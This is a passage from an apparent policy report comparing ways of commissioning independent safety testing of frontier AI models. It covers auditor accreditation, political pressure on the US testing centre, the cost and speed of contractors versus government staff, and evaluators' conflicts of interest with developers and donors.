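4. The clearinghouse acts as a neutral intermediary and assigns auditors to audits.

Having a clearinghouse assign auditors changes their incentives more than any other part of the proposal. An auditor that relies on a developer for repeat business may be lenient, but under the proposal its next job would come from the clearinghouse. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that central assignment and payment make reports more accurate. However, the clearinghouse needs enough firms to choose from. If only two accredited firms could test a model's knowledge of biology, and one had advised the developer, the clearinghouse would have to assign the other.

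The voluntary fees are a weak point because a company can stay out if it expects a harsh audit, or leave after receiving one. There are also few large developers. If six companies paid equal shares, losing one would cut the budget by a sixth. Customers or insurers might insist on an accredited audit, which would make leaving more expensive.

Garcia and Siegel Singh don't ask an independent federal agency to do the testing because they expect two rulings, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, to erode neutral technical oversight by agencies and expose agencies to more partisan influence. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. *Slaughter* concerned President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, whom the law let a president remove only for cause. Given these rulings, Garcia and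 Siegel Singh think Congress should make sure that agencies can still oversee private auditors.

*Loper Bright* matters less here than they suggest. It concerns whether courts defer to an agency's reading of the law, and a body that measures how well a model can hack doesn't need that deference until it starts issuing orders. *Slaughter* matters more, but it would probably affect a federal clearinghouse too. Neither ruling explains the current problems of CAISI, the American testing centre, which never had an independent agency's legal protection. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time.

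### Who already tests

Governments also test AI models, which the proposal overlooks in its premise that AI safety claims "still rely entirely" on companies and the vendors they select. In May 2026 the American centre signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It also leads a taskforce on national security risks that includes experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that British and American government tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

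Nor do companies select every outside tester. Most outside assessments, as *Frontier AI Auditing* observes, use public information and products that anyone can try.

A narrower version of the claim holds. American government testing depends on voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline. Researchers who see only the public product cannot check what a company says about its internal safeguards. The American centre has not published its findings since June 2026. An American hospital choosing an AI system can therefore read the company's own account, tests by outsiders with limited access, and whatever the British institute has published about that model, but not its own government's assessment.

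### Political control of the American centre

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, is now also its acting director. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the new testing agreements, without explanation.

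On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the president's executive order of 2 June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

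The *Journal*'s headline linked the restrictions to growing national security concerns. There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help an attacker. But a general pause also stops reports that carry no such danger. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) credited the centre with showing publicly how leading Chinese models compare with American ones, which is information the administration has reason to want public.

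The first explanation for the secrecy no longer applies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September. A coalition wrote to the president on 9 September asking him to publish it, in a letter posted online by ARI (2026), an advocacy group. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. It reached an agreement with the administration in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

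In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official told The Information that the officials were being moved because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

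On 8 November the Associated Press then reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who spoke anonymously. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The story quoted one critic, Siegel Singh, who already had a proposal for replacing this system.

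The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It replied with a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

None of these accounts shows that anyone changed a test result, and much of the detail comes from anonymous officials. Moving testers closer to political leaders isn't proof of interference either, since Britain's institute also moved to the centre of government and still publishes its findings. The long halt in publication is stronger evidence. If the centre's reports were public, outside experts could at least look for signs of political pressure in them.

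Scale AI published the results of DualChem, its joint chemistry test with the centre. This suggests that an outside partner can sometimes keep informing the public when a government body cannot, although the government had agreed to that work.

### What the White House prefers

The White House has a different answer to who should check AI companies. In an accord of 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia pledged to hire outside auditors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

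The accord leaves room for later laws or regulations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

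Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). One might have its safety controls assessed by the firm that helped design them, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main dangers. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

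American policy consists of self-policing by companies and classified government tests under the June executive order. Supporters of accreditation object to both, because the public cannot check the government's tests or assume that the companies' auditors are independent.

### Two other designs

AVERI, a nonprofit founded by a former OpenAI policy chief, also wants private auditors under public supervision, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported. It led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, which is more specific than the accord about what an audit should establish and proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all developers of advanced AI. At Level 2, auditors get more internal information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole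 company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

These levels would help a reader judge an audit, because under the accord a brief test of a public chatbot and a long inspection of a company's internal systems could both count as outside evaluation. AVERI's paper also proposes attaching conditions to each finding, so that a conclusion lapses when the model or its safeguards change enough to undermine it.

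To protect independence, the paper recommends that auditors disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of the nonprofit's standards. Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, all of which could win work under such a system.

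The advocacy group Fathom promotes independent verification organisations. Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* proposes that the government choose safety outcomes and license these expert bodies to verify that products achieve them. The bodies would compete for developers' business. Developers might take part for the market advantage, insurance cover or partial protection from lawsuits that certification brings.

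| Design | Who approves auditors | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation's clearinghouse | Federal accreditation system | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in, through fees |
| AVERI's auditing standards | An accreditation programme within the field, with a nonprofit overseeing auditors | The company, within standard terms | Usually the company, though the paper urges alternatives |
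| Verification organisations | Government, through licences | The company | The company |

The idea of verification organisations has reached Congress in a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft of 2 June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which has sections on both the American testing centre and independent verification. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as converging on the approach.

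Competition among verifiers should encourage better tests if developers want rigorous verification, but it rewards the verifier that is easiest to satisfy if they mainly want the certificate and its legal protection. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar objection and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money. But some insurers already exclude harm from AI because the risks are new, poorly understood and potentially catastrophic. Insurers may need good audits before they can set a price, so someone would still have to decide which auditors are competent.

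### Officials still need expertise

Accreditation reduces the testing a government must do, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good test. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, points out that independent audits need criteria for the audits as well as for the auditors. Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to work from, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that in AI it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and that there is little agreement about the main risks.

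The accreditor would also need to revise its standards constantly. With a token limit that was adequate a few years ago, hacking tests would now badly understate the danger. To notice this, the accreditor needs people who follow the experiments closely, just as an informed buyer does.

The United States may be losing such people. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the Trump administration has cut the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. That agency is one of three that must set up the classified tests under the June order. The testing centre, on its small budget, would struggle to both accredit a whole industry and test models.

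The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists wants to use as assessors could supply some of the missing expertise. Their agreements with government sponsors restrict outside work, so they depend on those sponsors rather than on developers' fees. This makes them a better protection against industry pressure than against political pressure.

### Two kinds of capture

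Accredited auditors can still end up serving the companies they are supposed to check. Rating agencies had official recognition from the US financial regulator before 2008, but the issuers of mortgage securities paid for their ratings, and many top-rated securities collapsed. Oversight of the auditors can also fail. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the oversight board planned to inspect, some of them from former board employees. The financial regulator fined the firm $50 million in 2019. AVERI's proposed waiting periods between jobs would address part of this problem.

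The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. If a verifier misses a fault and the certificate limits the developer's liability, an injured person could be worse off than with no certificate.

Politicians can also capture the market by controlling who enters it. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. An administration that dismissed a testing director partly over his links to Anthropic might also refuse to accredit evaluators it disliked. The June order already lets officials choose "trusted partners" for early access to powerful models, and the Federation of American Scientists complains that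 officials have published no criteria for choosing them. A federal clearinghouse would concentrate this power further, because it would both accredit auditors and assign their work.

Published criteria and a right of appeal would make such decisions easier to challenge. Organizations outside government could also handle some functions. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent nonprofit manage a shared industry fund. Assessors would qualify through a record of red-teaming and strong internal security. AVERI's nonprofit overseer would also put day-to-day decisions further from ministers or a president, although the government could still block its standards.

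Recognition in several countries would further protect auditors, because one that lost its American accreditation could keep working elsewhere. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already expects developers of models with systemic risks to give external evaluators free access. If European officials set credible qualifications for those evaluators, an American administration could no longer decide alone who was fit to test the leading models.

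## Whether outside work is cheaper and faster

Supporters of outsourcing expect an outside specialist to cost less than a permanent team and start sooner, while supporters of public teams doubt both. The best test would be to have civil servants and a contractor carry out the same evaluation and compare the costs, but no government appears to have published such a comparison. Contract notices, pay scales and audits allow a rougher one.

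### What a government researcher costs

AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement that closed in September 2026, lists five pay levels at the British institute, from £65,000 to £145,000 a year. A mid-level researcher earns about £110,000, including a base salary of £61,620 and a technical allowance. The institute adds a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base salary, or about £17,900. Employer's National Insurance, a payroll tax of 15% on pay above £5,000, adds £15,750. In total, the researcher costs the institute about £143,600 a year.

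Offices, equipment, managers and support staff also cost money. If we assume they add 40%, the researcher costs about £201,000 a year, or £16,700 a month. The same calculation gives roughly £10,700 a month at the lowest level and £21,900 at the highest.

Dividing the institute's £66 million in annual funding by its 100 or more technical staff gives a much larger figure of up to £660,000 each, or £55,000 a month. This cruder method overstates the cost of a researcher because the budget also pays for grants and outside contracts, but it includes computing, which testers need and the lower figure omits. The comparisons below use the lower figure, £16,700, so they tend to understate the cost of government staff.

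### What the contract money would have bought

Trail of Bits received £406,100 for two months of work. At £16,700 per staff-month, that would pay for about 24 staff-months, or 12 institute researchers working full-time for the same two months. The table shows the same calculation for five British contracts.

| Supplier and period | Price | Rate | Staff-months at £16,700 | Full-time staff over the same period |
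|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, two months in 2023 | £487,325 | £244,000 a month | 29 | 15 |
| Trail of Bits, two months | £406,100 | £203,000 a month | 24 | 12 |
| Pattern Labs, twelve weeks | £293,151 | £24,000 a week | 18 | 6 |
| Mila, ten months | £720,000 | £72,000 a month | 43 | 4 |
| SaferAI, period not published | £63,543 | – | 4 | – |

The last column gives the break-even team size for each contract. Trail of Bits cost about as much as the same number of institute staff if it had 12 people on the job full-time, and twice as much if it had six. The notices don't list the size of any supplier's team, so a high monthly rate could reflect high fees or a large team.

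If Trail of Bits charged £2,000 per person per day, the contract would have bought 203 days of work, or about five people for two months. An institute researcher who works 220 days a year costs about £914 a day, so the contractor would have cost a little over twice as much. But if an institute researcher costs £55,000 a month, the same money would have paid for fewer than four of them for two months, and the contractor would have been cheaper. The result depends on how much of the institute's computing and support should be included in the cost of a researcher.

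Pattern Labs' price rose 50%, probably because the institute bought four more weeks at the same rate. At the final rate of about £24,400 a week, the original price would have covered eight weeks, though DSIT's amended notice no longer shows the original end date.

Consultancy suppliers told the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, that departments often extended a contract once the fixed price had run out (*Use of consultants and temporary staff*, 2016). A government can therefore end up paying much more than the first price of a short contract.

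The prices of other British contracts without a clear monthly rate can be converted into staff time. FutureHouse's biology tests cost the same as 14 staff-months, Deloitte's benchmarks 24, and Faculty's second contract 63. The £5 million award to Rethink Priorities would pay for about 300 staff-months, or 25 researchers for a year, which would be a sizeable addition to a technical staff of just over 100.

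### The European lots

The EU tender spreads its money much more thinly. At €1.15 to the pound, the £201,000 researcher costs about €230,000 a year.

| Lot | Value | Per year over three years | Staff-months | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN weapons | €1.8m | €600,000 | 94 | 2.6 |
| 2. Offensive hacking | €2.0m | €667,000 | 104 | 2.9 |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8m | €600,000 | 94 | 2.6 |
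| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2m | €400,000 | 63 | 1.7 |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.2m | €400,000 | 63 | 1.7 |
| 6. Tools for testing agents | €1.08m | €360,000 | 56 | 1.6 |

The average is about €504,000 per lot per year. The lot values come from *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, whose author works for a procurement adviser, but they add up to the total in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A July 2025 copy of the European Commission's notice gives a slightly higher estimate of €9.33 million. All these figures predate the bids, so the winners may have agreed to less.

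Six organisations share Lot 1, which would pay for fewer than three British institute researchers. It is worth about £43,000 a month, roughly a fifth of what Britain paid Trail of Bits. But Britain wanted a burst of work before a summit, while the Commission wanted steady support over three years. The Commission's own contract staff may also cost less than the British researchers, so its money might employ more people than the table shows.

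### What staff-months leave out

Computing is the largest cost left out. The notices for the British evaluation contracts don't show whether the supplier or the institute paid to run the models. The European Commission included software and cloud support in Lot 6, so part of that lot's budget could not have gone to salaries.

A count of staff-months also leaves out differences in researchers' skills. Twelve machine-learning researchers might not have been able to do the work of Trail of Bits' security specialists. When almost nobody has the necessary skill, the cost of an average employee is a poor guide to what a government would have to offer someone who does.

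Supervision adds to the cost of outside work. An institute researcher who spent one day a week for two months overseeing Trail of Bits would cost about £6,700, less than 2% of the contract. The added share is larger for small contracts. A month of staff time spent preparing and overseeing SaferAI's review would have added about a quarter to its price. Many departments may also supervise too little. In a government survey for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025), only 28% of respondents thought their organisation had enough in-house capability to track and improve suppliers' performance.

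Recruitment costs, by contrast, hardly matter. The National Audit Office calculated that the highest cost per hire among the main British departments in 2021–22 was £6,176, at the Treasury. That is about the cost of seven days of a researcher's time.

Some outside bodies pay less than government. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year offensive security post in June 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465. The lowest salary at the government's AI Security Institute is £65,000. An employer with low salaries could charge a substantial overhead and still cost less than the government's own team, if it can find and keep people at that pay.

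The American centre's agreement with Scale AI involved no payment, but the centre's specialists still spent time on it. A free benchmark saves taxpayers money if it meets a need the centre would otherwise have paid to meet.

### Contractors and civil servants in general

The evidence on price is better for ordinary government specialists than for AI evaluators. A 2016 National Audit Office study compared the cost of temporary and permanent staff in the eight most common job titles among specialist temporary staff hired through the main government agreement in 2014–15. These titles covered 379 full-time posts and included software developers, project managers and aeronautical engineers. The auditors matched each title to the nearest civil service grade. They added employer pension contributions, holiday and sick pay to the permanent salaries, and agency fees to the temporary rates.

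The temporary specialists cost an average of £526 a day, against £206 to £269 for permanent equivalents. The auditors concluded that filling the posts permanently could save up to £26 million a year. They found little difference in cost for clerical and administrative staff, which suggests the gap for specialists comes mainly from competition for scarce skills.

The auditors said their comparison matched jobs to grades only approximately, and they left out recruitment, training and payroll costs. Where departments couldn't hire experienced specialists, temporary staff saved them the cost of training people from scratch. The figures also cover individuals working under a department's direction, whereas a firm such as Trail of Bits uses its own managers and methods and takes responsibility for a finished product.

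The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found a wider gap in 2025. Using a survey of 120 public organisations and further data from departments, it estimated that the average digital contractor costs three times as much as a permanent employee. Across the public sector, contractors made up about 18% of digital and data staff but 40% of the staff cost, which also gives a ratio of about three to one. This ratio compares averages, so if contractors tend to be more senior or do more technical jobs, part of the gap reflects different work. The older study matched job titles, so it is the better guide to how much extra a government pays for the same job.

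The review blamed headcount limits, which made it easier for managers to bring in an expensive contractor than to hire a cheaper employee. The Cabinet Office has since set out to reverse this. Civil Service World's *Growing digital profession will help government shed 7,000 contractors, Little tells MPs* reported that the department's permanent secretary, Cat Little, told MPs that replacing 7,000 contractors and consultants with civil servants could save up to £500 million a year (about £71,000 a post).

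These ratios probably overstate the saving from employing AI testers directly, because the British institute already pays far more than ordinary civil service rates. Its technical allowance raises a mid-level researcher's pay from about £62,000 to £110,000. A contractor who costs twice as much as a civil servant on the base salary would therefore cost only slightly more than this researcher. But pay for AI specialists outside government has also risen, and this has raised contractors' fees.

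Bringing work in-house can also go wrong. The environment department, Defra, ended a consultancy arrangement on a farm payments system after the Cabinet Office objected to high daily rates and the risk of depending on one supplier. Defra took over the work but underestimated its complexity and struggled to find people with the right skills. The National Audit Office's *Lessons learned* (2025) advises departments to start by assuming that their own staff are the best use of money. That advice makes sense when suitable people already work in government or are easy to recruit, which is often not the case for AI testing.

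### How often the government needs the skill

An outside expert with a higher daily rate can still cost less overall than an employee if the government only needs someone occasionally. If the expert costs twice as much per day, hiring them is cheaper when the government needs the skill for less than half the working year. At three times the daily cost, the threshold is a third of the year.

For example, suppose the British institute needs a virologist for 30 days a year to help with uplift studies. An outside expert who charges twice the daily cost of an institute researcher would cost about £55,000. Employing a virologist full-time would cost £201,000, and they would have little virology to do for the other 190 days. The two options would cost the same if the institute needed 110 days of work a year. An employee with time to spare can do research or help other teams, so the break-even point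 is somewhat lower.

This arithmetic supports hiring outsiders for rare biological studies more than for hacking tests, which the institute runs on new models throughout the year. An occasional need can also become permanent without anyone reviewing the arrangement. In 2016 the auditors found that one temporary worker at the Home Office had stayed seven years and cost about £1.4 million, or £200,000 a year.

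### How long buying and hiring take

| Route | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct award to Pattern Labs | Award to start of work | 17 days |
| Direct award to Mila, 2025 | First public notice to end of the waiting period | 36 days |
| EU tender | Announcement to first known start of work | About 9 months |
| Scale AI's research agreement | Announcement to first benchmark | About 20 months |
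| British civil service hiring, 2024 | Median time to hire, by department | 25–69 days |
| Critical posts at the US Government Accountability Office, 2024 | Average time to hire | 103 days |
| EU AI Office contract staff | Application deadline to a start during 2027 | About 4–16 months |

These intervals start and end at different points, so small differences between them mean little. None of the direct award figures includes the weeks officials spent deciding what they wanted.

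The British Taskforce is the clearest case in which buying was faster. Faculty and Trail of Bits both had contracts within about three months of Ian Hogarth's arrival as chair. The Taskforce was also hiring, but its technical team grew by an average of nearly three people a month until May 2024. At that pace, hiring the 12 people that Trail of Bits' fee could have paid for would have taken over four months, and the summit would have been over by then. Experienced contractors could also start work as a team, without having to build one first as new employees would.

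Scale's agreement took much longer to produce a test, even though the process for signing it was short. The upheaval at the American centre may have contributed to the delay. Under an unpaid agreement, the government also has no fee to withhold if the work is late.

Europe's tender was slow. The Commission announced it in April 2025, and Technopolis Group began work in January 2026. Technopolis's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* and FAR.AI's announcement both appeared in early February. But hiring would not obviously have been faster. The Commission's latest call for AI Office contract staff closed on 8 September 2026, for posts that may open at any point in 2027. Candidates must pass a standard EU selection test, and the first contract lasts one year, with extensions possible up to six years.

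### Hiring and clearing a specialist

British departments can hire faster than their reputation suggests. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2024) gives median times between 25 and 69 days for all kinds of jobs below the senior civil service, in campaigns that finished between April and June 2024. American hiring appears slower. GAO OIG, the internal watchdog of the Government Accountability Office, found an average of 103 days for critical posts in the 2024 fiscal year, against a goal of 80 days for federal executive branch agencies.

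Time-to-hire figures cover only successful recruitment campaigns, and half of the British government's digital and data campaigns failed in 2024, up from 22% in 2019. If each attempt has an even chance of success, filling a post takes two attempts on average. At 69 days each, that is about four and a half months, not counting any notice the new employee must work at an old job.

Security clearance can take longer still. AISI's *Careers* says that two intermediate levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and that the highest level usually requires ten. A biosecurity expert who has just arrived from abroad would usually have to wait that long to qualify. Many of the institute's jobs avoid this problem. The red-team post, for example, requires only a basic check, though the institute strongly prefers candidates who qualify for a further one.

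Outsourcing avoids the wait for security clearances only if the supplier already has cleared staff or the work doesn't need them. Contractor employees who handle classified material normally need the same clearance as civil servants.

### Speed and competition

The fastest purchases in Britain were all direct awards, which skip competition. Government consulting has long had this problem. Auditors found that British departments awarded or extended 43% of consultancy work without competition in 2014–15, usually because they were short of time or believed that only one supplier had the skills. A full process could take up to nine months in some cases, about as long as the EU tender.

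A National Audit Office director warned in Civil Service World's *How can government get the best value from using consultants?* that appointing consultants at the last minute drives up costs and that hurried purchasing limits competition. The Taskforce had good reason to hurry in 2023 because the summit was approaching. By 2026, major model releases are frequent enough that a government can expect to need urgent testing, even if it can't predict the exact dates.

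Governments can prepare by keeping a standing list of approved suppliers. In its 2025 report, the National Audit Office found that departments' own lists could provide technical advice faster than an open competition and at better value than a direct award, but it did not quantify either advantage. The British institute's purchasing system and the American ordering agreements for biology and chemistry tests also rely on suppliers approved in advance. SecureBio received its first American task about two months after it signed the general agreement.

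Competition does not guarantee a low price, either. Rethink Priorities' British contract drew 18 bids but still cost twice the first estimate. Officials put quality well ahead of price, so they may have chosen a larger or better programme. Unlike the officials who hired Trail of Bits, they could at least compare other suppliers' offers.

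## Who pays the outside organisations and whom else they serve

The price a government pays for outside work depends partly on who else funds the organisation doing it. Scale AI could build DualChem without charging a fee because it earns its money elsewhere. Officials can use Epoch AI's published figures for free because donors cover most of the organisation's costs.

Those other payers may care what the organisation finds. Some are AI developers that own part of a tester, buy its services or commission a test. Others are donors that support many groups in the same field. Personal relationships can also create a conflict, even without any payment. Nobody appears to have shown that any of the conflicts described here changed a published result, but outsiders can rarely repeat the work to check.

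### Developers as clients and owners

Scale AI mainly sells training data to AI developers, as FedScoop noted when the company became a testing partner of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2025. It therefore had a conflict of interest from the start, because it expected developers to use its test results to improve their models before release, and it sells the kind of data they would need to do so.

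The conflict grew in June 2025, when Meta, which develops its own models, paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new AI laboratory but kept his seat on Scale's board. Google and OpenAI, both customers, reportedly cut back their work with Scale. Scale said it remained independent and would protect its customers' data.

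The US institute signed its agreement with Scale four months before Meta invested in the company, and their partnership produced DualChem about sixteen months after the investment. Meta could gain from a test that made rival models look less safe, but Scale could not easily have biased DualChem, because government specialists helped set its scope and chemists wrote the questions. Testing unreleased models is a bigger worry, because a developer that accepted Scale's offer of voluntary testing would be showing its next product to a company nearly half owned by a rival.

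In Britain, Faculty has had a different conflict of interest. Rainbow Radio's *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones* (2025), a republished Guardian article, reports that the company resold AI models, notably OpenAI's, while testing models for the AI Safety Institute. It had also tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Faculty did not disclose which companies' models it had tested for the government.

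The government had earlier defended the choice by pointing out that Faculty did not develop a model of its own. But a reseller, like a developer, earns more when a model sells well. If Faculty found a serious weakness in OpenAI's safeguards, it would be reporting a fault in a product it sold, whereas reporting one in a competitor's model could help its own sales. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law, said Faculty had to explain how it kept its advice independent and avoided using what it learned at the institute in its other business. Faculty replied that it had worked on AI safety for a decade and that governments and developers trusted it because of that expertise. The department responsible for the institute declined to comment.

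The article gave most attention to Faculty's work on military drones. Coulter (2025), in *Faculty AI's defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech*, reported that around 70 of Faculty's roughly 400 staff worked in its defence team. The team's head, Andrew van der Lem, said staff could opt out of defence projects and that many people had treated the Guardian story as an advert. This work gives Faculty little reason to misjudge a chatbot's safeguards, though people may object to it on ethical grounds. Faculty's deal with the French developer Mistral, which Coulter also describes, matters more for testing. The two companies had agreed to help introduce each other to potential clients, so Faculty had a commercial interest in the success of at least two developers.

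In January 2026, Accenture, a much larger consultancy, agreed to buy Faculty. According to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026), Faculty's staff would join Accenture, and its chief executive would become Accenture's chief technology officer. A government that had checked Faculty for conflicts of interest would need to check again, because Accenture has far more clients. In December 2025, for instance, Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Anthropic's model, Claude.

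Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture as one of the company's evaluators, along with METR and SecureBio. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can probably meet the second condition because its annual revenue is about $70 billion. But the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, says in its open letter that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and Accenture would probably not meet this stricter rule.

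SecureBio has an American agreement for biology tests and a share of the European contract on chemical and biological weapons, and it now also evaluates Anthropic. Working for governments as well as a developer gives it experience that each can use. But the EU's private biology tests may come from people who work closely with one of the developers being tested.

### Developers as funders of tests

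In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Leading models solved less than 2% of them. The following month, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored just over 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming it in public. Epoch asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 launch. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know.

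A contractor complained in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that most people had expected Epoch to keep the questions and answers private and run the test alone. According to Fortune (2025), Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. OpenAI could still have raised a model's score without training on the problems, by using them to choose between versions of the model.

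Epoch then made several changes:

- It set aside 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.
- It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they started work.
- It promised to disclose sponsors and access terms to the public without waiting for someone to ask.

Epoch also kept the right to test any model on FrontierMath and publish the score, and OpenAI's funding did not prevent it from publishing an unflattering one. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch measured a score of about 10%, below OpenAI's earlier figure. The earlier figure may still have been accurate, because the released model was a different version, OpenAI had used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

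Epoch AI works for both governments and AI developers, so officials who hire it need to know about its other clients and its investments. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists consultations for Britain's science department in 2024–25 and for the EU AI Office in 2026. It also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI. The page names the projects but not the fees, so readers cannot work out how much of Epoch's income comes from developers. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, as part of a diversified portfolio, while publishing estimates of how much computing power the industry will need.

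According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks its clients to pay a market rate. It refuses work where the fee depends on the outcome, and it removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. This resembles ordinary auditing and has the same weakness, the need for repeat business.

Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that in 2025 it received no money from developers themselves, but that 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donations had no restrictions on their use, but 38% of Transluce's income still depended on the goodwill of people who worked at two of the companies it might have to criticise.

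METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by employees of leading developers or at their direction. Its earlier position was less strict. In an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it was open to such donations if they came from people who were not senior decision-makers and made up less than half its funding. Developers still give METR significant free use of their models, which it would otherwise have to buy.

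| Organisation | Money from developers or their staff | Main safeguard | Remaining conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Bans both sources | Free use of models |
| Transluce | 38% of 2025 revenue, all from employees | Publishes the share each year | Donors' wealth may depend on the companies |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees | No pay linked to results; recusal of staff | Needs repeat business |
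| Epoch AI | Fees for commissioned work | Discloses sponsors and data access | Does not publish the fees |

### A few large donors

An evaluator that refuses developers' money usually has to rely on philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is an especially important donor in this field. It mainly distributes the fortune that Dustin Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

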